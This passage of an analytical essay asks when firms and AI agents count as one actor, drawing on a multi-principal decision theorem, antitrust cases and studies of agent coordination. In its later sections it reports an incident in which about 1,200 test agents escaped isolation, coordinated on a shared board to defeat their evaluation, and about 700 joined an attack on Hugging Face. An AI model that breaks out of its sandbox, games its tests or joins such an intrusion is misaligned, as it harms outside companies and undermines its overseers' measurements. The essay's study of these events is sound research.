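No fixed weights can produce the bet. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot always gives the cake to Bob. Between one third and two thirds it always splits the cake, and above two thirds it always gives the cake to Alice. The colour makes no difference in any of these ranges. (At exactly one third or two thirds, two plans tie. Critch and Russell show that even if the robot uses the colour to break the tie, either Alice or Bob still expects less than 27.)

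Their main theorem shows that the controller must instead use each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that principal. After each observation, it must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given to the observation. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so we can rescale them to add up to one.

Suppose the two van owners begin with equal weights but disagree about tomorrow's weather, and it rains:

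| | Owner 3 | Owner 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight × probability | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| New weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Owner 3's weight is now above two thirds, so van 3 gets all the urgent parcels. If the day had been dry, van 7 would have got them. If both owners give the same forecasts for the next day, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06 if it rains again, or return to 0.5 each if it is dry. The same method works for all ten owners. If five of them gave rain a probability of 0.8 and the other five gave it 0.2, each weight would start at 0.1. After a rainy day, the first five owners would have weights of 0.16 each and the other five 0.04 each.

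A small disagreement may not change how the dispatcher divides the parcels. If the forecasts had been 0.6 and 0.4, the weights after rain would also be 0.6 and 0.4, and the dispatcher would still split the parcels.

Before the weather is known, both owners should prefer this arrangement to a split. Each believes there is an 80% chance of getting all the parcels, so each expects 24 points rather than 20. They can't both be right, because their expected points add up to 30 whatever the true chance of rain. At least one owner's true expectation is therefore 15 or less. The plan is Pareto-optimal only by the owners' own beliefs, and it doesn't protect them if those beliefs are wrong.

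Once it has rained, the owner who lost the bet also has a reason to leave the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such an agreement works only if the principals are willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. They also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them in response to the disagreement. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an owner who misstates a forecast to gain influence, or owners who keep intervening after the dispatcher has started work.

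### Whether shifting priorities still make one agent

On one reading of this result, the dispatcher is still one agent. Critch and Russell prove that a plan is Pareto-optimal for several principals exactly when it is the best plan for one particular decision problem. In that problem, a hidden coin toss at the start selects owner 3 or owner 7. The selected owner's beliefs are true, and only that owner's utility counts. The starting weights are the odds of the coin. Rain is then evidence about how the coin landed, and an ordinary reasoner would update the weights in the same way using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

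On this reading, the dispatcher follows one rule throughout and learns from what it sees. A woman who plans to cycle to work unless it rains is still the same person on a wet morning. Anyone who knows the dispatcher's rule and the weather can predict which van will get the parcels, and the dispatcher can still make a promise on behalf of all ten vans.

On the second reading, the single agent is only a mathematical convenience, because nobody tosses a coin. The dispatcher knows that it handles several owners' money, and the weight of 0.8 isn't the probability of anything in the city. It also has no weather forecast of its own. It assumes an 80% chance of rain when working out what is good for owner 3 and a 20% chance for owner 7. This is a problem for anyone who counts actors by coherent goals. Carol Rovane, for example, requires an agent to be committed to resolving its contradictions, but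 the dispatcher has to keep this contradiction to serve its owners well.

Critch and Russell compare the controller to a person who holds the stakes in a bet. Alice and Bob bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, and a third person decides who gets the money. That person makes one decision, but Alice and Bob are still two parties with opposite interests in it.

The first reading seems right about who decides, and the second about who the parties are. The theorem starts with separate utilities and beliefs and never merges them. Suppose owner 7 was certain that it wouldn't rain. When it rains, the dispatcher multiplies her weight by zero, and no later observation can raise it. If there are only two owners, the dispatcher now acts exactly as it would if owner 3 owned both vans. But owner 7 still has a van, pays for its fuel and loses money when it stands idle. We therefore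 can't use the weights to count the parties, because the weights only determine whom the dispatcher serves.

### Why a conspiracy needs two actors

American courts have faced the same question about firms under the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law. Section 1 of the act forbids any "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. Nobody can conspire alone, so defendants can avoid liability under section 1 by showing that they were a single actor.

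The leading case began in 1972, when the Copperweld Corporation bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing that its previous owner had run as a division. Copperweld moved the business into a new subsidiary that it owned outright. A former Regal manager then formed a rival, Independence Tube, and ordered a mill from a supplier called Yoder. Copperweld sent Yoder a warning letter, Yoder backed out, and Independence opened nine months later than it could have. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired but that Yoder had not, so the only conspirators were a company and its own subsidiary. The jury set damages of about $2.5 million, which the judge tripled under the Sherman Act.

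In *Copperweld* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict by five votes to three. The majority explained that Congress had treated joint action more strictly than the conduct of one firm because joint action removes independent decision-makers from the market. Customers lose a choice when two firms that used to pursue their own interests start acting together, but not when two officers of one firm agree on a price, because the officers were not competing with each other. If such an agreement counted as a conspiracy, courts would have to review almost every decision in which two employees took part.

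The majority applied the same reasoning to a parent and a subsidiary that it owns completely. It gave two reasons for counting them as one:

- **Interests.** The subsidiary acts for the benefit of its only shareholder, so the two companies have a "complete unity of interest".
- **Control.** The parent can take full control whenever the subsidiary stops serving it. The majority compared the companies to several horses pulling a vehicle under one driver.

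The majority relied on Copperweld's power to overrule Regal as the sign of real control, no matter how often Copperweld used it. The appeals court had upheld the verdict partly because a jury could weigh facts such as whether the two companies had separate managers, offices and bank accounts. The Supreme Court thought these facts had little bearing on competition, since Regal had worked in much the same way when it was a division.

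An earlier case showed what can happen if the count depends on legal form. In 1951 the Supreme Court held that two subsidiaries of the liquor company Seagram had conspired with each other. Seagram responded by turning its subsidiaries into divisions, which nobody thought could conspire. The *Copperweld* rule removes the incentive to do this. Under the same rule, the delivery company that moves each of its ten vans into a separate subsidiary would still be one actor under section 1.

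The majority admitted that its rule leaves a gap, because one large firm can restrain trade as much as two smaller ones acting together. Other provisions still apply to that firm, including the ban on monopolisation. The majority also left open how to treat a company that its parent only partly owns. A parent that owns 60% of a van company may control every decision, but it must share the profits with the other owners.

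In *Copperweld*, control and interests both pointed to one actor, so the case can't show which matters more. The result fits both the one-centre view and the principal-based view.

### Thirty-two teams and one licensing company

In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the league's 32 separately owned teams were a single actor when they licensed their logos through a shared company. Each team owns its name and logo. In 1963 the teams set up the company, NFL Properties, to license their logos together. For decades it licensed several manufacturers at once. In 2000 the teams voted to let it grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok a ten-year licence to make hats for all 32 teams. American Needle lost its own licence as a result and sued. The teams replied that they were a single actor in licensing their logos and so couldn't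 conspire.

Two lower courts agreed with the teams. The appeals court reasoned that no team can produce a football game alone, and that the teams share an interest in promoting football against other entertainment. The teams also licensed their logos through a single company with its own managers and shared most of the revenue equally, so they looked rather like one business.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said the question is whether an agreement joins separate decision-makers who pursue separate economic interests and might otherwise compete, not whether the parties "'seem' like one firm or multiple firms in any metaphysical sense". To a hat maker, the Saints and the Colts are two possible suppliers of logos. Each team would profit from selling its own hats, whatever happened to the profits of NFL Properties.

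The justices also rejected the argument that the teams counted as one entity because they needed each other. A nut is useless without a bolt, but a nut manufacturer and a bolt manufacturer can still make an illegal agreement.

They were not persuaded by the single management either, because competitors could otherwise escape the law by setting up a joint company to sell all their products. They also observed that a joint venture with one management is usually a better way to run a cartel. Suppose two van owners charge $6 for a delivery that costs them $5, and carry 100 parcels between them. They make $100 in total. If both charge $8, they carry only 80 parcels but make $240, or $120 each. Each owner is then tempted to charge $7.90, take nearly all the parcels and make about $230. If both give in, the price falls again. A dispatcher that sets both prices removes the temptation, so the agreement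 lasts longer.

*American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the case as the converse of earlier ones such as *Copperweld*, where what looked like several actors was one. In *American Needle*, what looked like a single actor was several.

Counting the teams as many meant that a court had to examine whether their agreement restrained trade unreasonably, not that the agreement was illegal. The justices expected many forms of cooperation to pass, since the teams have to agree on matters such as the schedule of games. The ten van owners could similarly argue that a common dispatcher prevents traffic jams at the loading bays, but they would find a common price list much harder to defend.

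This is good evidence that separate interests make separate parties, but it isn't conclusive. The teams controlled NFL Properties and could vote to change what it did, so a defender of the one-centre view can say that the teams were the real centres of decision and NFL Properties only carried out their wishes. To rule this out, we would need a case where the owners can't overrule the controller.

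### The European economic unit

EU competition law applies to an "undertaking", meaning an economic unit, even if it legally consists of several companies or people. Odudu and Bailey, in *The Single Economic Entity Doctrine in EU Competition Law*, point out that this raises the questions of whether members of one unit can make an illegal agreement with each other and which of them can be liable for what the unit does. Treating a group of companies as one actor protects a parent's arrangements with its own subsidiaries, but it can also make the parent liable for a cartel that only a subsidiary joined.

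The European Commission fined several companies in the Dutch chemicals group Akzo Nobel €20.99 million for taking part in a cartel, and held the parent company liable along with them. The parent objected that owning all of a subsidiary's shares doesn't prove that it controls what the subsidiary does. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the objection in 2009. According to the judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, the test is whether a subsidiary decides its own conduct on the market or follows its parent's instructions in all material respects. European Sources Online's summary of the ruling says that full ownership is enough to presume that the parent has decisive influence, and the parent then has to prove otherwise.

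The parent had also argued that only influence over commercial policy in a narrow sense, such as prices and distribution, should count. The lower EU court had rejected this argument and considered all the economic, organisational and legal links between the companies. Unlike the *Copperweld* majority, it was therefore willing to hear evidence about how the group worked day to day, but the parent failed to persuade it.

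The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) made the test more specific. Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought two trucks from a subsidiary of Daimler. The Commission later found that Daimler had colluded with fourteen other truck makers, and Sumal sued the subsidiary for €22,204.35. The judges held that Sumal could do so if it proved that the usual links joined the parent and the subsidiary, and that the subsidiary's business had a specific connection with the subject of the cartel. Selling the trucks covered by the cartel would normally be enough to show that connection.

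The judges called the undertaking a "functional concept" because its boundary depends on the agreement in question. A Daimler subsidiary that ran only a staff canteen might belong to the same group but not to the unit that fixed truck prices. This comes close to the view that the count depends on the purpose of counting, although the law sets that purpose and the company can't choose it.

| Case | Question about control | Question about interests | Result |
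|---|---|---|---|
| *Copperweld* | Can the parent take full control at any moment? | Does the subsidiary act only for the parent's benefit? | One actor |
| *American Needle* | Would the teams decide separately without the agreement? | Does each team have its own profits at stake? | Thirty-two actors |
| *Akzo Nobel* | Does the subsidiary follow the parent's instructions? | No separate question, but full ownership creates a presumption of control | One unit, unless the parent proves otherwise |
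| *Sumal* | Do economic, organisational and legal links join the companies? | No separate question, but the subsidiary's business must be connected with the cartel | One unit for that cartel, if the victim proves both |

The European test in *Akzo Nobel* and *Sumal* concerns parent companies and their subsidiaries, and a dispatcher that owns none of the vans is not a parent. Taken out of context, the test's wording could make the ten vans one unit, since every van follows the dispatcher's instructions. But that broader reading would let rivals escape the ban on price-fixing by obeying a common price-setter completely. The American justices refused to allow that result in *American Needle*.

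### Landlords who share pricing software

RealPage's software, which helps landlords set rents, is closer to a dispatcher that none of the owners runs. In late 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, claiming that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

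The renters accused the defendants of fixing rents and exchanging sensitive information about prices and leases, according to a notice from the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). The defendants who settled denied any wrongdoing. A landlord normally wouldn't tell a rival what its tenants actually pay or how many of its flats will soon be empty. If both landlords send this information to the same program, the program can use it to advise each of them, even if they never speak.

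These landlords are separate actors under the test in *American Needle*, even though one program advises them all. Each keeps the rent from its own buildings and could set its rents alone. Two buildings with the same owner count as one actor under *Copperweld*, because the owner has nobody to conspire with.

Besides establishing that there are several actors, the renters would have to show an agreement. This can be harder to prove with software than with the football teams, which held a vote. Landlords who buy the same program might have agreed to raise rents together, or each might have bought it for its own reasons, just as rival shops may use the same brand of till. Even if the renters proved an agreement, a court might still have to decide whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

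The courts did not decide these questions in the renters' main case. The two sides settled for $359,925,000, and the lawyers wrote in a July 2026 notice that the court hadn't decided who was right. Strupp and Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, both report that the court approved the settlements in October. Strupp quotes a legal expert who warned that this is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

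The US government had also sued RealPage, and *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved their settlement in May 2026. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, but it must stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. North Carolina was still pursuing its own case at that point. It had alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham. Other authorities have since settled with individual landlords, including the District of Columbia, which agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two of them in September.

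The terms of the government's settlement fit the principal-based view well. WSOC-TV reports that RealPage agreed to stop using "unaffiliated data" to calculate rents. If "unaffiliated" has its ordinary meaning, landlords may still share one program, and the program may still combine data from buildings with the same owner, but it may not carry private information from one owner to another. The settlement therefore separates the landlords by ownership, even though they use the same software. But a settlement is a compromise and doesn't bind courts in later cases.

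A rental program also has less control than the vans' dispatcher, which can overrule every van. If a landlord can reject a recommended rent, the program's control is weak, and even the one-centre view would count several decision-makers. If the dispatcher also set delivery prices, the vans' owners could claim that they had made no pricing decisions. But they would still have chosen to hand those decisions to a common price-setter, and after *American Needle* a court could treat that choice as the agreement.

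### What the theorem leaves out

A dispatcher that sets prices according to Harsanyi's theorem would do roughly what competition law forbids. The two van owners each make $50 at a price of $6 and $120 at $8. Both prefer the higher price, so no dispatcher that follows a Pareto-optimal plan for them would keep charging $6. At $8, the 80 remaining customers each pay $2 more and 20 parcels go undelivered, but the weighted sum doesn't include these losses because the customers aren't the dispatcher's principals. In *American Needle*, the justices similarly noted that illegal restraints often serve the parties to them at other people's expense.

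Judges and economists therefore ask different questions about the same controller. Critch and Russell ask what it should do once several principals have agreed to share it. They hope that better ways of sharing will make joint ownership more attractive, so that rival countries might, for example, build one powerful AI system together instead of racing to build their own. A court asks whether the principals would have competed if they hadn't shared the controller. A dispatcher that handles its owners' disagreements perfectly could still do badly by the court's standard if those owners would otherwise have competed.

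Both approaches nevertheless begin by identifying whose interests are at stake. If one company owns all ten vans, every weight in Harsanyi's sum applies to the same earnings, so the weights make no difference, and under *Copperweld* the company has nobody to conspire with. If the vans have ten owners, Harsanyi's sum has ten utilities, and a court following *American Needle* would look at ten sets of profits. Under both approaches, this difference remains even though one dispatcher controls all the vans.

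If the ten owners exchanged their vans for shares in a single company, they would normally become one actor, because each would then earn more only if the company did. The harder cases are those between sharing a dispatcher and merging, such as when the owners keep their vans but pool their earnings and promise never to leave. In *American Needle*, the government proposed treating competitors as one if they had effectively merged part of their business and no longer competed in it. The justices saw no need to rule on this proposal, because each team still owned its logo and could decide at any time to license it alone.

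## Agents that act together without a controller

The other disputed case is the self-organising fleet. It has one owner but no dispatcher, so it is ten actors on the one-centre view and one on the principal-based view. If actors are counted by goals, the number would depend on how the vans' agents behave towards each other.

Experiments can measure how closely agents without a controller work together. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how more than a thousand agents organised themselves, even though nobody had planned for them to meet.

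### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked when a set of agents is only a collection of individuals and when it works as an integrated group. The experiments used a guessing game that other researchers had tried on people. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many players there are. After each round, they all get the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

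Suppose ten agents must each say a whole number so that the total is 53. If they all say 5, the total is 50, and if they all then move up to 6, it is 60. They could swing between 50 and 60 forever, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. To win, three agents could say 6 while the other seven stay at 5, but nobody can tell them which three. Human groups reliably solve the game by falling into different roles.

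The main experiment had 600 groups, each with ten copies of the model GPT-4.1. Riedl gave 200 groups each of three prompts:

- **Plain.** The agents got only the rules of the game.
- **Persona.** Each agent also got a character, with a name, an occupation, a personality and values.
- **Persona and others.** Each agent got a character and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

No agent in these groups could command another. Riedl wrote all the prompts, but that is closer to giving the agents standing rules in advance than to directing them as they act.

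### Information that only the group carries

Riedl's main measure is synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. For example, suppose a stairwell lamp has a switch at each end and is on whenever the switches point in opposite directions. If each switch is set by a coin toss, you learn nothing about the lamp from seeing one switch, but you can work out whether it is on from seeing both. The opposite of synergy is redundancy. Two accurate thermometers on the same wall are redundant because reading the second adds no information.

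To look for synergy in a whole group, Riedl calculated this score:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target. X₁ is how far the first agent's guess is from an equal share of the target, and X₂ to X₁₀ are the same for the other nine agents. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means the group's current error carries more information about its next error than the ten agents' guesses do when we add up what each carries separately.

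For example, suppose the group's error carries 0.5 bits about the next error. If each of the ten guesses carries 0.02 bits, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If each carries 0.2 bits, the score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. But the ten guesses might all carry the same 0.2 bits, which the formula would then subtract ten times, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy.

Riedl also measured the synergy between each pair of agents, and how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no synergy.

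| | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score above zero | Yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | Yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error | Not detectably | Not detectably | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

The groups in the last column come closest to a team. Their agents kept to different roles, and their guesses were tied to what the group did next. Riedl concludes that the instruction to think about others turned a collection of individuals into a collective. But these groups did not win significantly more often than the others. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted winning, but groups with more of both did better. To do better, the agents apparently had to respond to the same goal by doing different things.

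The result applies to groups in general and doesn't establish that any particular group is integrated. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Only about 3.5% of the individual experiments had a p-value below 0.05 on the group score, and chance would produce about 5% if the test were perfectly calibrated. Three other models gave broadly similar results, but the small model Llama 3.1 8B usually kept swinging between too high and too low. All the experiments used the same game.

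### Why synergy doesn't make an actor

The stairwell lamp has as much synergy as two switches can have, but nobody would treat it as a party to a contract. Riedl similarly warns that synergy describes how parts relate to a whole and doesn't imply sophisticated thought or consciousness. It also arises in very simple systems, such as models of how a contagion spreads.

We also can't use the group score to decide which groups to treat as one actor, because both the coordinated groups and the plain groups, which Riedl describes as uncoordinated, passed it. Feedback may be part of the reason the plain groups passed. If the group's total is too high, all ten agents learn this and tend to lower their guesses, so the group's error helps predict its next one even if no agent is adjusting to any other. However, Riedl found that baselines without coordination didn't explain the synergy.

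Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They also describe a stricter test than the ones in the guessing game. Under this test, a feature of the whole group, such as its error, must predict the group's future in a way that the full state of its parts does not. It requires detailed knowledge of how all the parts behave, and Riedl's experiments relied on the two easier tests. Riedl is an author of both papers, so the second clarifies the method rather than independently checking the results.

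Measuring synergy also requires choosing a definition. With two agents, the theory divides the information they carry into four parts: what only the first carries, what only the second carries, what both carry, and what they carry only together, which is the synergy. Only three equations relate these four unknowns, so researchers have to define one part before they can calculate the others. Several definitions exist, and some rest on incompatible requirements. The number of parts also grows so fast with the number of agents that a full calculation is impractical for six or more, so the guessing-game study looked at pairs and threes within its groups of ten.

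For counting actors, the most useful point in Riedl and Rosas's paper is that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts have no synergy, because they can carry only redundant information. To have synergy, the parts must do different things, or at least work in different contexts. Ten vans that had identical software, saw the same data and always made the same move would score zero for synergy, but anyone who counts actors by their goals would have good reason to call them one actor. Riedl and Rosas note that people use "integration" both for this kind of oneness and for cooperation between different parts. Synergy measures only cooperation, which also occurs between separate actors, such as rival firms that trade with each other.

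### A message board with 1,200 users

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

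Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how these agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had received a task that was accidentally impossible. They still wanted to pass the test, and a method that worked for one might work for all.

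One agent started the board on the evening of 8 July with a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 others were posting. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator, dividing the work into projects and assigning agents to them.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took on more of the work. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments they accepted. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the main coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth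 to nearly a half. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and the main coordinator contributed only some of the assignments for it.

The agents developed rules as they worked. An agent could claim ownership of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one project, a shared file vanished while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It announced a countdown, and when no one vetoed this, it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

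The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another found that somebody had changed shared work despite its request to hold off. It wrote in its reasoning that whoever did this was reckless or malicious, and decided to undo the change.

Anybody could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had announced a signing key. The agents evidently needed to tell one another apart to work together, which is some evidence against treating the board as a single mind.

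### Volunteers and refusals

Some of the agents' projects needed experiments that could ruin the experimenter's own test. Certain agents recruited volunteers that were close to the end of their budgets. One volunteer's run ended right after its experiment, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its recorded reasoning, the agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and decided to go ahead, although the investigators aren't certain that it did.

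Other agents put their own task first. One agent proposed a type of risky experiment and prepared to run it, then judged that the danger to its own result outweighed the small benefit. It removed its preparations minutes before submitting its work.

Few agents refused outright. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but few changed their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to participate.

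In one case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private data set and first asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the plan because it regarded the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The second agent had probably joined the attack, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's systems.

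### A shared identity or an exchange of favours

An agent might risk its own test for others it had met a few hours earlier because it had come to see itself as a member of their group. The essay *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that some agents called the collective a "swarm". It suggests that this identity could have spread through the board, since each agent that adopted it would write messages that encouraged others to do the same. An agent that thinks of itself as part of a swarm might then follow assignments, imitate its peers and put the group's interests first.

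The other explanation is that the agents were trading favours. A reader proposed this in a comment on the essay, arguing that training rewards a model for completing its own task, so an agent helps others because they might help it later.

There is some direct evidence of trade. One agent asked another to run a process that might help with its task and offered to do the same in return, and the other agreed. But Wijk and colleagues found few such cases. Agents far more often shared what they had learned without asking for anything in return. The investigators also didn't notice agents leaving the shared work to others while they concentrated on their own tasks, which a self-interested trader would be tempted to do.

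The volunteers' behaviour is even harder to explain as trading favours, because an agent whose run is about to end can't collect a favour in return. But their sacrifices may have been smaller than they look, and so required little loyalty, because many of the agents thought the scoring program would disqualify them for something they had already seen. One that agreed to end its run early wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

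The agents' language is also weak evidence of a shared identity. The agent just quoted had a very large budget left, and before agreeing it compared what "we" would lose with what the "team" would gain, using "we" to mean only itself. Others wrote more like members of a group, including one that told itself to obey the collective. According to the essay, both explanations may be partly right, and the published excerpts can't show which mattered more.

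The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Four of the seven categories bear on the dispute:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
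| To help peers, strengthen the collective or return a favour | 21 |

The last row combines the two explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them. The first two rows suggest that neither is needed to explain what most of these agents did. They thought the attack might help with their own tasks, and something that helped one agent could also help the others. Ten rival van owners might lobby together for lower parking charges for the same reason, without feeling like a team or owing each other anything.

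Training could also explain the cooperation. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may have treated a message from the board as an instruction, the way a subagent treats a message from its orchestrator. Wijk and colleagues didn't test this, because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

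The three investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had nearly all the relevant transcripts, about 1,300, but many were millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Instances of Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also had no time to check the table's classifications in detail.

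More importantly, they couldn't run the internal research model themselves. To test whether the agents helped each other as a trade or because of a shared identity, somebody would have to put similar agents on a similar board and change one thing at a time. If agents helped just as much when nobody could return the favour, trade would look unlikely. If they stopped helping when their prompts described each as a separate individual, a shared identity would look more important.

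### Where a model draws its own boundary

Douglas and colleagues have run experiments on that kind of change. Their paper *The Artificial Self* argues that a model's picture of itself affects how it behaves, and that human ideas such as "self" and "identity" often fit AI systems badly. A person rarely has to ask what "I" refers to. *Models differ in identity propensities*, a write-up of the experiments, lists six answers that a language model could give:

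- the single instance
- the weights, which all the copies share
- the collective, meaning all the instances running at the same time
- the lineage, meaning the model family across its versions
- the character that the model presents
- the whole system, including its memory, tools and social setting

In one experiment, the researchers offered models sensible identities based on natural boundaries like these, along with some deliberately bad ones. The bad ones ranged from a vague professional description to an identity that makes no sense when read carefully. In another, they used many sensible identities and varied both the boundary and the kind of agency the description gave the model.

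*Literature Review*, a summary of the paper, reports that the models tended towards coherent identities, and that changing the boundary could alter a model's tendency to take harmful actions as much as changing its goals did. According to the essay on swarms, the models' choices were also unstable, and a chat about an unrelated topic could shift them if the user held a particular theory of AI identity.

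*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* challenges the finding about coherence. It repeats the choice experiment with a contradictory version of each identity. If models also settle on these, as the title claims, their preference for an identity doesn't show that the identity is coherent.

These experiments make the shared-identity explanation more plausible. If one user's assumptions can change where a model draws the boundary of its identity, messages from hundreds of peers might change it too. But this is an inference from conversations with users to a board of agents, and nobody has tested it on the model behind most of the board's agents. The board also doesn't exactly match any of the six boundaries. About 1,200 agents from two models used it, out of tens of thousands running at the time. An agent that identified with the board would have drawn a new boundary around whichever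 agents happened to be posting there.

Actors would also be harder to count by their goals if what an agent counts as itself could change. If a conversation led a van's agent to identify with every copy of its model, it might start to read "maximise my earnings" as referring to the whole fleet's earnings, although nobody had changed the instruction.

### Counting the agents on the board

On the one-centre view, there were about 1,200 actors. The main coordinator could not overrule another agent or stop it from running, and requests to hold off worked only when other agents respected them. In 21 of the 30 agents they sampled, the investigators found no work that traced back to the coordinator. The shared memory that the board gave its users is one of the weaker signs of central control. OpenAI could end any agent's run, so it had more power over the agents than any of them had over the others,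 but it wasn't directing what they did on the board.

On the principal-based view, the agents were one party because they all worked for OpenAI. That may be the right count for deciding who is responsible for the attack, but it leaves out most of what happened. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of the agents' skills, and the agents on the board were trying to defeat that measurement. They also disagreed with each other over shared work and vetoes, and those disagreements weren't conflicts between OpenAI's interests and anybody else's.

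The count by goals is less clear. If each agent's goal was to pass its own test, there were about 1,200 separate goals, which the same discovery could have satisfied. This fits the reasons most agents gave for joining the attack, and the case of the agent that backed out of its own experiment. The view that there was a single group actor could be defended on the grounds that the board met List's conditions for an agent. Its shared notes worked like beliefs, including a mistaken one about how OpenAI would score the test. Its projects worked like goals, and it could act through its users. The projects outlasted individual agents, as when the founder handed over its notes.

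This reply has some force. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the board's results alone. But they also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Because the agents' own aims explain so much of what they did, the board seems closer to Scharpf's collective actor, which depends on its members' preferences, than to a group with a mind of its own. Agents that gave up a good chance of passing for the sake of the group would be the best evidence against this reading, but the clearest volunteers believed they had little chance left.

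On the purpose-based view, Hugging Face could treat the attack as one intrusion while shutting the agents out, since it had to remove all of them. OpenAI had to count the two models separately when it decided which ones to restrict. Anyone who wants to know why an agent would refuse to join has to count individuals, because treating the board as one attacker overlooks the agent that stayed out.

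## How the count changes who is held accountable

Being accountable can mean paying for a harm or fixing its cause, and these can call for different ways of counting the actors. Suppose van 3 hits a pedestrian while working in the company fleet. Its camera missed her, the dispatcher's schedule left no time to slow down, and van 7's agent had wrongly reported that the crossing was closed. If the fleet counts as one actor, she can claim compensation without knowing any of this, but the company may never find out either and can pay her without fixing any of the three faults.

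If the vans and the dispatcher belong to different firms and count as separate actors, the search for who is liable is more likely to reveal the faults. The pedestrian may be worse off, though, because each firm can argue that the accident wouldn't have happened without the others. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He was dissatisfied with blaming whoever is at the top, which can punish a person who had little control, and with blaming the whole organisation, which hides the differences in what its members did.

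When a multi-agent system does harm, people can blame either the orchestrator or the system as a whole. But the system can also count as one actor when deciding who pays and as many when deciding who was at fault. For example, OpenAI could answer for the attack on Hugging Face as one company and still have to work out which of its agents took part.

### When each van is its own company

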